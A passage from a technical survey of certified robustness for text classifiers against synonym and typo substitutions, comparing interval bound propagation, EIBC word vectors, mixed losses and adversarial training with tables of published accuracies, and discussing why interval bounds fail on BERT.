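| Box and κ both grow | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Full-size box from the start, κ grows | 46.6 | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| Box grows, κ fixed | 69.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
| Both fixed from the start | 66.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

When training started with a full-size box, the CNN lost 5 points, the LSTM 19 and the bag-of-words model 22. Most of that loss disappeared when κ was also fixed. A plausible explanation is that with a small κ, the network first learns ordinary weights with many opposing paths, and training then has difficulty removing them as the weight on a very loose bound rises. Growing κ did not help when the box grew too. A fixed κ did 0.5 to 2 points better, a gap small enough to be chance with 1,000 reviews.

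In another experiment, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to tell whether the first and last words of a sequence of 3 to 10 words were the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After 50 epochs of ordinary training, 50 in which the box and weight grew, and 17 at their final settings, the LSTM had a certificate for all 1,000 test sequences. Without the ordinary epochs, training got stuck. This is evidence that an LSTM can learn to carry information past words an attacker controls while keeping its intervals tight enough to certify, at least in sequences of up to ten words.

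For the CNN, the learned layer before the box added about 20 points, far more than the schedule did. To find out what the layer learns, Jia and colleagues compared the width of each word's box before and after the layer, relative to how much the vectors vary across the vocabulary. The layer narrowed the box for 78.2% of the words that have substitutes after certified training, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training of the same network, so most of the narrowing comes from minimising the bound.

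### Word vectors made for narrow boxes

Better word vectors can help even without certified training, as Huang and colleagues found with counter-fitted ones. Those vectors also helped their IBP-trained classifier, but slightly lowered its clean accuracy.

Counter-fitting reduces the angle between synonyms, however, while the size of a box depends on how far apart the vectors are in each separate number. A method that targets the box itself comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. (The lead author is not the Wang behind FGPM.) For each word w, they add up the largest distance to any substitute in each number of the vector:

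D(w) = sum over j of [ max over w′ in S(w) of |e(w)ⱼ − e(w′)ⱼ| ]

For "good", the largest distance is 0.2 in both z₁ and z₂, so D is 0.4. They prove that, for a network with fixed weights, shrinking these distances lowers an upper bound on the width of the final intervals.

Minimising D alone would pull the whole vocabulary together, because chains of synonyms link words with quite different meanings. The full loss, called EIBC, therefore also pushes w away from randomly drawn words u:

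D(w) + 10 − average over u of min(distance from w to u, 10)

Training pushes two words apart only until the distance between them reaches 10. A lower cap leaves words too close together and reduces clean accuracy, while a higher cap lets the boxes grow again and reduces certified accuracy.

Suppose training with this loss moves "great" and "fine" halfway towards "good", to (1.1, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.55). The box around the three words is then the half-size box from the training schedule, and the lower limit on s is 0.2. This time the certificate is valid because the words have moved and the box contains all three.

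Wang and colleagues tested EIBC on a CNN with three filter sizes. The table gives certified accuracy, with every word that has a substitute free to change:

| Training | IMDB (%) | Yelp (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.7 | 88.7 | 69.2 |
| EIBC vectors, then ordinary training | 72.4 | 89.5 | 66.9 |
| EIBC and IBP together | 84.8 | 93.7 | 77.0 |

Vectors trained with EIBC alone came close to full IBP training if the layers above them were then trained normally for only one epoch. Further epochs reduced certified accuracy, as one would expect if nothing in the loss keeps the intervals narrow. The combined method needed half as many epochs as plain IBP training, and a run on IMDB took half an hour on one NVIDIA RTX 3090.

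Part of the high score on IMDB comes from a looser treatment of words that can't change. Wang and colleagues kept most words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, unlike Jia and colleagues, because some Yelp reviews would otherwise be empty. Under Jia and colleagues' stricter rule, certified accuracy on IMDB was 82.4% for the combined method and 76.2% for plain IBP. The improvement over plain IBP shrinks from 8 points to 6, which is still large.

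The distance measure matters a great deal. Summing the differences over all the numbers in the vector gave 84.8% on IMDB, and straight-line distance gave 81.5%. Using only the number in which two words differ most gave 60.6%, well below plain IBP, presumably because each update then narrows the box in only one of hundreds of directions.

EIBC also helps when the defender's word list is incomplete. Wang and colleagues trained on a random subset of each word's synonyms and certified against all of them. Plain IBP lost accuracy quickly as the subset shrank, while classifiers with EIBC vectors and ordinary training were fairly stable. Wang and colleagues have not extended the method to transformers, where the bounds on attention are loose.

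### The price in clean accuracy

Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for Jia and colleagues' CNN on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for their bag-of-words model on SNLI. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell by about 2 to 6 points.

These classifiers underfit their training data. The certified CNN correctly classified only 86% of its training reviews, a lower accuracy than the ordinary CNN had on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, so a lack of capacity is probably not the cause. Jia and colleagues suggested that the many permitted swaps might act as noise, or that better optimisation or tighter bounds might be needed.

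Mao and colleagues' later work on images supports a more specific explanation. Intervals are exact only when no paths oppose each other, and this condition severely restricts what a two-layer network can compute. A network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights has d² combined effects of an input on an output, each positive or negative. If the network's intervals are exact, only 2d − 1 of these signs are free, and they determine the rest. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100.

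Training pushes networks towards this restricted form. This is strong regularisation, meaning that it limits how closely a network can fit its data. Mao and colleagues argue that IBP training often regularises networks more than robustness requires. Their table for a four-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 includes SABR, a method by Müller and colleagues that finds an adversarial image and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. Each pixel can change by at most 2/255, and the certified figures come from a precise verifier instead of IBP.

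| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2 | 0.001 | not given |
| SABR | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |

SABR's network has far looser intervals than the IBP network but scores better on both kinds of accuracy. At the larger limit of 8/255, its lead in certified accuracy nearly disappears (31.2% against 31.0%), and its tightness rises to 0.95. Strong regularisation seems hard to avoid when the permitted changes are large.

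The network's depth and width also matter. When Mao and colleagues trained CNNs of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at 7 layers. Wider layers kept helping, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the width of a standard 7-layer network raised its certified accuracy on test images from 55.85% to 56.18%, so it is unsurprising that Jia and colleagues gained little from a wider network.

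### Mixing adversarial and interval losses

A weaker bound term reduces the regularisation, but the ordinary loss then gives the network little reason to resist attacks. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, replaced the ordinary loss with the loss on an adversarial example. Their simplest version, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) · L(adversarial example) + α · L̄

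The first term is at most the true worst-case loss, since the attack may miss the worst input, and the second is at least that loss. Moving α from 0 to 1 turns adversarial training into IBP training. In the small classifier, the adversarial loss is 0.60 (for "great") and the bound is 0.80, so α = 0.5 gives a combined loss of 0.70.

De Palma and colleagues estimated the true worst-case loss with a slow, precise method and found that the α whose mixture came closest to it often didn't produce the best network. The best α varied greatly with the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 it was between 0.001 and 0.01 at a pixel limit of 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255. They also tried mixing the logit differences or the logarithms of the losses, and after careful tuning all the versions performed about equally well.

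Melis and colleagues changed the adversarial term of the loss and kept the bound term. They first train a teacher network on PGD attacks, then train a student network to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows. Matching the teacher's probabilities requires only a finite gap, which may make the loss easier to combine with a bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had 88.7% clean accuracy, but a verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student had 79.2% clean accuracy and 65.1% certified accuracy.

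The next table compares the results of this method, AD-CERT, with figures that Melis and colleagues quote from CTBench, a benchmark of older methods retuned under common conditions. TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs, used here with a pixel limit of 1/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) | TinyImageNet (%) |
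|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

For small perturbations, the mixed losses improve both clean and certified accuracy by about 8 points or more over plain IBP. At 8/255, they improve clean accuracy by 5 or 6 points and leave certified accuracy almost unchanged.

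Some of the apparent progress may come from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) automatically searched each method's settings and compared the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, instead of comparing one network per method. Older methods did considerably better than in their published results. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, plain IBP was among the best choices when clean accuracy matters more, while mixed losses kept a clear lead at the smaller limits.

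Kaulen and colleagues found that plain IBP gave better trade-offs when training spent longer on the ordinary loss and moved to the bound gradually. Jia and colleagues saw no benefit from growing κ, but they compared only certified accuracy, so their table would not have shown a gain in clean accuracy.

Published figures for images are probably too high as well, because researchers commonly choose settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on held-out training images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their settings on separate development texts, as did Huang and colleagues.

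### Applying mixed losses to text

A mixed loss for text would need only a small change to the existing objective. Jia and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all combine the bound with the loss on unaltered text. Replacing that text with an altered version found by HotFlip or by a search among synonyms would give MTL-IBP for word swaps. The search would slow each training step, but one gradient computation may be enough, since De Palma and colleagues used a one-step attack in most of their experiments.

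The gains on images may not fully carry over to text. De Palma and colleagues, Kaulen and colleagues and Melis and colleagues tested only images, and the first two groups warn that their results may not hold for other kinds of data. Much of the benefit at small perturbations depends on verifiers that can run for many minutes on one image and certify networks whose intervals are loose, whereas the text classifiers get their certificates from IBP itself. De Palma and colleagues note that a less precise verifier calls for a larger α, which brings back some of the regularisation that the mixture was meant to reduce.

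Some evidence suggests that mixed losses can work with certificates that take little compute. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certified 34.6% of images for an MTL-IBP network with α = 0.5, compared with 35.4% for De Palma and colleagues' main MTL-IBP result, which used the compute-heavy verifier. On TinyImageNet, their networks beat the earlier certified results even without such a verifier. A mixed loss therefore seems worth trying on a small text classifier, particularly when a budget keeps the number of swaps low.

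## Measuring robustness and comparing the two defences

A defender wants to know the classifier's true robust accuracy, the share of test texts for which it gives every text in the perturbation set the correct label. Long texts have too many versions for anyone to compute this directly, but the two figures that researchers can measure enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

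Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 reviews right, an attack changes its answer on 20 of those, and IBP certifies 55. Its true robust accuracy is then between 55% and 70%. For each of the 15 reviews that withstood the attack but weren't certified, either the attack missed a harmful swap or the bounds were too loose, and we can't tell which from these two figures. If the perturbation sets are small enough, we can find out by running the classifier on every version of each review. The accuracy measured this way, called exhaustive accuracy, equals true robust accuracy.

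The inequality holds only when both figures refer to the same texts and the same permitted changes.

### Limits from both sides

Jia and colleagues measured both figures on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. They trained each of three kinds of model in three ways: with ordinary training, with augmentation (adding four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data), and with IBP. Each range in the table runs from certified accuracy to accuracy under the genetic attack.

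| Training | Bag-of-words (%) | CNN (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 to 9.6 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 0.0 to 6.9 |
| Augmentation | 3.5 to 34.6 | 0.3 to 35.2 | 0.0 to 33.0 |
| IBP | 68.9 to 70.5 | 74.2 to 75.0 | 63.0 to 64.7 |

Only 8 of the 1,000 reviews remain undecided for the IBP-trained CNN, compared with 349 for the augmented CNN, whose true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The lower limit for IBP is still far above the upper limit for augmentation, so a stronger attack or tighter bounds could narrow the ranges but couldn't reverse the order.

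This protection lowers the CNN's clean accuracy by 8 points, to 81%. Jia and colleagues varied the number of random copies from 1 to 64 to see whether augmentation could offer similar protection at another setting. More copies helped somewhat, but accuracy under attack never got very high.

Augmentation with random copies does much better on SNLI, where the attacker may change only one of the two sentences. On all 9,824 test pairs, the range for a bag-of-words model was 7.7% to 68.5% with augmentation and 72.7% to 75.0% with IBP. IBP is still ahead, but by a few points instead of about 40. The sentences are short, so a few random copies presumably cover more of the attacker's possible changes.

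Jia and colleagues also looked at the reviews where the genetic attack succeeded. Replacing one word was sometimes enough to change the ordinary CNN's prediction. It classified "I've finally found a movie worse than..." as negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found". In other reviews the attack needed many changes, 15 in one case. IBP training nearly eliminated these longer attacks, so the genetic attack usually either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed.

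The IBP-trained CNN was also less confident on the original versions of the reviews where the attack succeeded. It gave the correct class more than 70% probability in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN and 87% for the augmented one. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning sign for the IBP-trained classifier, but not for the other two.

### Trying every altered text

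Jia and colleagues did not include adversarial training (ADV), so their results don't show which of the two defences is better. Huang and colleagues included both, training small CNNs on film reviews and AG News. They used HotFlip to choose training examples for ADV and to attack the finished classifiers. They allowed three changes per film review and two per news item, few enough to try every combination. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under HotFlip and exhaustive accuracy.

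| Permitted changes | Ordinary training (%) | Random changes (%) | ADV (%) | IBP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review typos | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
| Review synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| News typos | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

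For typos in reviews, ADV scores slightly higher than IBP under HotFlip's attack, at 74.9% to 73.1%, but the exhaustive check gives 25.8% for ADV and 73.1% for IBP. On about 890 of the 1,821 test sentences, HotFlip failed to fool the ADV classifier although there was a combination of typos that would have fooled it. For synonyms, the gap between the defences is much smaller, with ADV at 74.6% and IBP at 76.5%, and ADV's clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher.

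Which classifier is better overall depends on how often someone attacks it. Suppose an attacker alters a share p of all incoming texts and always finds a harmful version if there is one. The classifier's overall accuracy is then

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · exhaustive accuracy

With review typos, IBP gives more correct answers than ADV once p, the share of texts the attacker alters, exceeds about 9%. The threshold is about 35% for news typos and about 63% for synonyms. A defender who cares more about attacks than about ordinary errors, as a spam filter's operator might, would switch to IBP at a lower p.

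The difference between typos and synonyms comes largely from the size of the perturbation set. A classifier is robust on a sentence only if it classifies every version correctly, but adversarial training typically shows it one altered version at a time. Suppose that after training, each version independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an error. A sentence with 5,136 versions, the most for synonyms, then has a 95% chance of having no version that causes an error. With 1,436,026 versions, the most for typos, that chance is below one in a million. Real errors aren't independent, because similar versions tend to fail together, but a larger set is still more likely to contain a version that causes an error.

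HotFlip's quick search also misses more of the harmful versions in a larger set, whereas IBP's limits cover them all at once.

Size is only one factor. A news item can have 260,282 versions with up to two typos, about 50 times the maximum for synonyms, yet exhaustive accuracy for ADV is only 3.9 points below its accuracy under HotFlip. A likely reason is that these classifiers average over all positions in the text. Each output of the convolution depends on ten neighbouring characters in the news classifier and five in the review classifier. Two typos can therefore affect at most 20 outputs in a news item of up to 300 characters, while three typos can affect up to 15 in a review, which may have only 35 characters.

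Huang and colleagues also gradually raised the budget to six changes. For synonyms, accuracy under HotFlip levelled off at the larger budgets, while the exhaustive check kept finding new sentences where the classifier failed. An attack that stops improving as the budget grows may have reached the limits of its search. The exhaustive check became infeasible at four typos or six synonyms.

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) describes a second comparison with exhaustive figures, in which the attacker may also swap neighbouring characters. To keep the exhaustive check feasible, the experiment allowed changes only in the first 35 characters of a news item, and only one swap and one typo per film review. Dashes mark figures missing from the paper.

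| Training | News: clean / HotFlip / exhaustive (%) | Reviews: clean / HotFlip / exhaustive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 / 71.5 / 60.1 | 77.0 / 36.5 / 23.0 |
| ADV with HotFlip | 86.6 / 85.7 / 84.9 | 71.4 / 63.9 / 34.8 |
| Intervals only | – / – / 86.9 | 58.8 / – / 47.0 |

On news, the two defences perform similarly. On film reviews, interval training has the higher exhaustive accuracy, but its clean accuracy of 58.8% is poor for a task with two classes. Robust accuracy means little without clean accuracy, because a classifier that answered "positive" to every review would be right about half the time, and no attack could change its answers. Its robust accuracy would be about 50%, which neither defence reaches here.

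The same experiments show that accuracy under HotFlip can also greatly overstate robustness to word changes. When the attacker could delete minor words such as "the", duplicate words and substitute synonyms, each up to twice, the HotFlip-trained classifier scored 69.0% under HotFlip but 51.0% when every allowed combination of changes was tested (exhaustive accuracy). The paper's method, A3T, combines the two defences by using intervals for substitutions and a search for the other changes. With a thorough search in training, it raised exhaustive accuracy to 59.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.2% to 77.7%.

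### Both defences under the same attack

The main direct comparison for longer texts and larger models is in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the paper on DNE. Its tables have rows labelled ADV and IBP, where IBP refers to the methods of Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues.

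The ADV row is less clear. Zhou and colleagues describe it only as adding adversarial examples during training, and refer to *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019). That paper is about translation models, and its training method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss once, and use it to score every possible word swap, as HotFlip does.
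2. Make the three swaps with the highest scores all at once, without recomputing the gradient in between.
3. Train on a weighted sum of the loss on the original sentence and the loss on the altered one.

This takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Michel and colleagues let the training search use any word in the vocabulary, or words with scrambled letters, so Zhou and colleagues presumably adapted it to synonyms. If they kept the limit of three swaps, the search was weak for IMDB, where reviews average 255 words and the attacker may change nearly all of them. The ADV row therefore shows results for one fast form of adversarial training rather than the best available.

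The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under the genetic attack, which ran here without a language model to reject unlikely words. Zhou and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Data and model | Clean, ADV (%) | Clean, IBP (%) | Attacked, ADV (%) | Attacked, IBP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag-of-words | 86.4 | 79.6 | 77.2 | 66.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 87.0 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
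| IMDB, LSTM | 85.6 | 76.8 | 32.0 | 64.3 |
| AG News, bag-of-words | 88.8 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| AG News, CNN | 88.4 | 87.8 | 75.3 | 82.7 |
| AG News, LSTM | 92.4 | 84.0 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| SNLI, bag-of-words | 80.4 | 79.3 | 59.5 | 71.0 |
| SNLI, attention model | 81.9 | 77.3 | 65.2 | 70.5 |

ADV has the higher clean accuracy in all eight rows, by between 0.6 and 8.8 points. Under attack, each defence leads in four rows, but some of these leads are too small to be meaningful. With 1,000 texts, a figure near 72% is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the two defences are effectively tied for the CNNs on IMDB. For the LSTMs on IMDB, IBP leads clearly, with 64.3% against 32.0% for ADV, yet on the much shorter AG News items the two are level. Zhou and colleagues point out that long texts let the attacker make more substitutions, and a quick training search may not be able to prepare an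 LSTM for so many.

DNE did better than both ADV and IBP under this attack in every row, scoring, for example, 77.8% for the CNN on IMDB and 82.8% for the LSTM. However, it gives no certificate. For BERT on SNLI, ADV raised the score from 19.9% to 58.2%, but Zhou and colleagues give no IBP figure for comparison.

The attack columns also make the evidence for the two defences look equally good. When the genetic attack used its language model, accuracy on IMDB was 76.0% for the ADV-trained CNN and 75.0% for the IBP-trained one. The IBP figure exactly matches the one Jia and colleagues published, as do the figures for the other four models that both papers cover. Five exact matches are unlikely to be chance, so Zhou and colleagues probably took these figures from the earlier paper or reused its models and test texts.

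If so, the certificates of Jia and colleagues apply here too, and the IBP-trained CNN's true robust accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. We know only that the ADV-trained CNN's true robust accuracy is at most 76.0%. In the exhaustive checks by Huang and colleagues, attack accuracy overstated the robustness of ADV by 2 points for synonyms and by 49 for typos. IMDB reviews have far more versions than the inputs in either check, but the genetic attack is more thorough than HotFlip, so we don't know how large the error is here.

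Without the language model, the attack reduced the IBP-trained CNN's accuracy to 70.9%, below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had certified. The two results are consistent because the certificates cover only substitutions that the language model accepts, and the unrestricted attack used others.

### When the attacker uses another word list

In the comparisons so far, the attacker and the defender use the same or nearly the same substitutes. Li and colleagues argued that a defender can't control which synonyms an attacker uses, so throughout their 2021 benchmark the attackers chose synonyms using counter-fitted vectors and the defenders used GloVe vectors, as in the test of DNE and ASCC described earlier. The lists still overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defender's list were also in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's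 synonyms.

The attackers faced other limits besides the cap on the share of words they could change. Each word could have at most 50 candidate replacements, the altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, and the number of queries to the classifier could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler for some of the defences. SAFER classifies many copies of a text with randomly substituted synonyms and combines the results.

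| Defence | AG News (%) | IMDB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial examples added to the training data | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 19.4 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 39.5 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 45.3 |

FreeLB++ leads on both datasets without using any list. Giving SAFER the attacker's list raised its accuracy on AG News from 31.8% to 46.6%. The defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data has an advantage over the others because Li and colleagues generated those examples with knowledge of the attack.

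Zhou and colleagues had run a similar test, with a more favourable result for their own method, DNE. They trained CNNs and LSTMs with one set of synonyms and attacked them with TextFooler, which chose its own. DNE beat ADV by an average of 30.6 points on AG News and 13.4 on IMDB. In the benchmark, however, DNE did worse on AG News than simply adding adversarial examples to the training data. The two studies used different models and forms of adversarial training, and their tests also differed in severity. Zhou and colleagues took their training synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, as TextFooler does, so their two lists were probably closer than those in the benchmark.

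The benchmark has no results for IBP, so it doesn't show how accurate an IBP-trained classifier would be on texts altered with unfamiliar synonyms. The classifier's certificates would not cover these texts. It might still classify many of them correctly, but the EIBC experiments with incomplete word lists suggest that a classifier trained with plain IBP would lose a good deal of accuracy.

### What a certificate promises

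A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a wrong answer can have one too. When researchers compute certified accuracy, they know the correct labels and count only certificates for correct answers. In everyday use, nobody knows the label in advance, so certificates for wrong answers can't be excluded this way.

The CNN of Jia and colleagues gives a correct, certified answer for about 74% of IMDB reviews and a wrong answer for about 19%. Some, all or none of those wrong answers may also be certifiable, so between 80% and 100% of the certified answers are correct. The share is probably towards the upper end, since classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

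Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, centre their criticism on how people interpret certificates. A certificate concerns the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. People often describe this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the input being classified is clean. If an attacker has already altered the input, the classifier may certify the altered version, and the nearest input with a different predicted class may be the original. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate alone does not show whether someone has attacked the input. As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that gives every input the same answer, which can certify everything but is useless.

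Making every permitted word swap reversible can answer part of this objection. The altered text's perturbation set then includes the original, so a certificate for the altered text proves that the classifier would have given the original the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept the general point that a certificate protects against an attacker known to stay within its limits.

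The lists of Jia and colleagues don't quite have this property. A defender could add the missing reverse swaps, but this would make the boxes larger and yield fewer certificates.

Attackers can also make changes that a certificate doesn't cover. Cullen and colleagues show that an image certified against small changes under one measure can still be vulnerable to a change that is small under another. For text, the obvious gaps are unlisted synonyms, paraphrases and inserted words. Extending IBP to cover more kinds of change is not always practical. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) describes an attempt to adapt Huang and colleagues' method to inserted and deleted characters. The adapted version has to run every altered sentence through the first part of the network, so it takes about as long as running them all through the whole network, but gives only a bound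 instead of the exact answer. It also can't handle more than one edit. The paper's own method, which bounds how fast the network's output can change as edits accumulate, was at least 10,000 times faster.

Certificates can also help attackers. If a certificate shows that no change up to a certain size will alter the model's prediction, an attacker who can see it can skip those changes and start with larger ones. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

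Their broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protection, and that certificates will amount to "security theater". They consider two objections. The first is that an incomplete defence is still an improvement. They accept this in principle but expect complacency to cancel out much of the benefit. The second is that certificates are still research tools for technical users, and that developers can explain the limits when products arrive. They answer that technical users also need to know these limits, and that others may overestimate a certificate if nobody explains its scope.

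The logical part of this argument is sound, but the prediction about complacency has little evidence. Cullen and colleagues base it on experience with differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, rather than on studies of people who use certified classifiers. Jia and colleagues had been modest about what they proved, calling robustness to word swaps necessary but not sufficient for a model that truly understands language.

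### Common errors in reported figures

Several mistakes make published comparisons misleading:

- Comparing one defence's attack accuracy with another's certified accuracy. On IMDB, 76.0% for ADV is an upper limit and 74.2% for IBP is a lower one, so the pair doesn't show that ADV is more robust.
- Relying on a single attack. Zhou and colleagues included a defence called RAN, which replaces words with random synonyms both in training and in use. With BERT on SNLI, it was the best defence under the PWWS attack, at 72.7% against 68.2% for ADV. Under the genetic attack it fell to 27.0%, while ADV kept 58.2%.
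- Leaving out the attacker's rules. The same RAN-trained CNN scored 58.9% on IMDB when the genetic attack used a language model to filter its words and 39.9% when it didn't.
- Mistaking a blocked attack for a robust classifier. When SAFER averaged the logits of its altered copies, it scored 31.8% under TextFooler. When it took a majority vote instead, it scored 78.6%, with the same clean accuracy. TextFooler looks for swaps that lower the correct class's score a little, and a vote count often doesn't move until the answer is about to change, so the attack gives up. Li and colleagues advise averaging the logits when testing a new method.
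- Treating attack success rate as 100% minus attack accuracy. Attackers skip texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so undefended BERT has an attack accuracy of 19.1% on AG News and an attack success rate of 79.6%. The two measures can even rank defences differently. DNE has a slightly higher accuracy under TextFooler than ASCC, but the attack also succeeds slightly more often against it.
- Reusing old rows in a new table. Between the preprint by Zhou and colleagues and the published version, the undefended CNN's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS changed from 18.1% to 2.6%, while every ADV and IBP figure stayed the same. The apparent benefit of both defences grew by 15 points without any change to either.

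Misprints are also common, and simple arithmetic often reveals them. The published text by Zhou and colleagues gives RAN's accuracy for an LSTM as 8.1%, the preprint's figure, but their new table gives 35.5%. In the voting experiment by Li and colleagues, the column for the TextBugger attack lists undefended BERT at 27.2%, but their main results give 23.5% for TextBugger and 27.2% for BERT-Attack. The A3T paper lists one exhaustive accuracy for film reviews as 48.7%, but the stated gain of 15.7 points over 23.0% would make it 38.7%, which also fits the averages in the paper's text. The correction would put A3T below interval training's 47.0% on those reviews instead of above it.

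## Why interval bounds fail on BERT

Published comparisons lack an IBP result for BERT. Zhou and colleagues reported IBP figures for each of their smaller models on SNLI but left the BERT cells blank, because they considered it an open question whether IBP could handle BERT. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) built a BERT version of Jia and colleagues' method for *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. They list its certified accuracy as "N.A." on both IMDB and Yelp, where the original method with a small CNN reached 68.6% and 83.8%.

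Papers give different reasons why IBP fails on BERT. Zhao and colleagues write that the intervals grow exponentially with depth until they are too loose to use, so their method confines IBP to a shallow network in front of BERT. The same paper also calls IBP methods "often too computationally expensive". In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested IBP on CNNs and LSTMs but not on BERT, citing IBP's "high complexity". *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) attributes the problem to heavy computation and strict constraints.

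These explanations mix three claims. The evidence contradicts the claim that interval bounds cannot be computed for BERT, and strongly supports the claim that the bounds are too wide to certify anything. The third claim, that no training can narrow the bounds without ruining the classifier, is still open.

### Computing the bounds

BERT consists of matrix multiplications, additions, activation functions, attention and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers for each token. Jia and colleagues' interval rules cover the products and the softmax in attention. Layer normalisation also needs simple rules for squares, square roots and division. BERT's activation function, GELU, dips slightly below zero before it rises, so a program must check its lowest point as well as the two ends of each interval.

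Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to certify LSTMs and a model with attention in 2019. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) computed interval bounds for transformers of up to three layers, as a baseline for a tighter method. The same rules apply to twelve layers. Cullen and colleagues write that until very recently, interval methods and their relatives could handle few types of network, which is too pessimistic for intervals.

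Training time is not a convincing explanation either. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, each pass through the data took two to four times as long with certified training as with ordinary training, and fine-tuning BERT takes at most an hour on one TPU. Ten times as many passes, each taking four times as long, would take about 40 hours on the same hardware.

Attention does add to the memory needed. The exact interval rule picks the smallest and largest of four products before adding anything up, which standard matrix routines don't do. For a review of 256 tokens, the attention scores in one layer involve 256 × 256 × 768, or about 50 million, products, so there are about 200 million candidates. A slightly looser rule avoids this. If x and y have centres μₓ and μᵧ and radii rₓ and rᵧ, then x · y differs from μₓμᵧ by at most

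|μₓ| rᵧ + |μᵧ| rₓ + rₓ rᵧ

and ordinary matrix multiplications can add up these terms for all pairs of tokens. IBP on BERT would be slow and need a lot of memory, but it would produce bounds.

### Swaps that change the number of tokens

A more serious obstacle is that BERT splits rare words into pieces. Suppose "good" is a single piece but its substitute "splendid" is two. In "a good film with a weak ending", the swap moves "film" from the third position to the fourth, where "with" used to be. The box at the fourth position must then contain both words, which are not synonyms. If ten earlier words could each gain a piece, the box at a later position would have to cover eleven words of the original text, plus their substitutes.

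Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, conclude that IBP is inapplicable to models that read characters or pieces of words. This is largely right for word swaps, but Huang and colleagues were able to certify classifiers that read letter by letter because each of their typos replaces one letter with another and leaves the length unchanged. A defender could similarly restrict BERT's word swaps to substitutes with the same number of pieces as the original word. The pieces would then line up, so IBP could compute a box for each position, though the certificates would cover fewer swaps. The bounds would still be too wide, for reasons unrelated to word pieces.

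### How wide the bounds are

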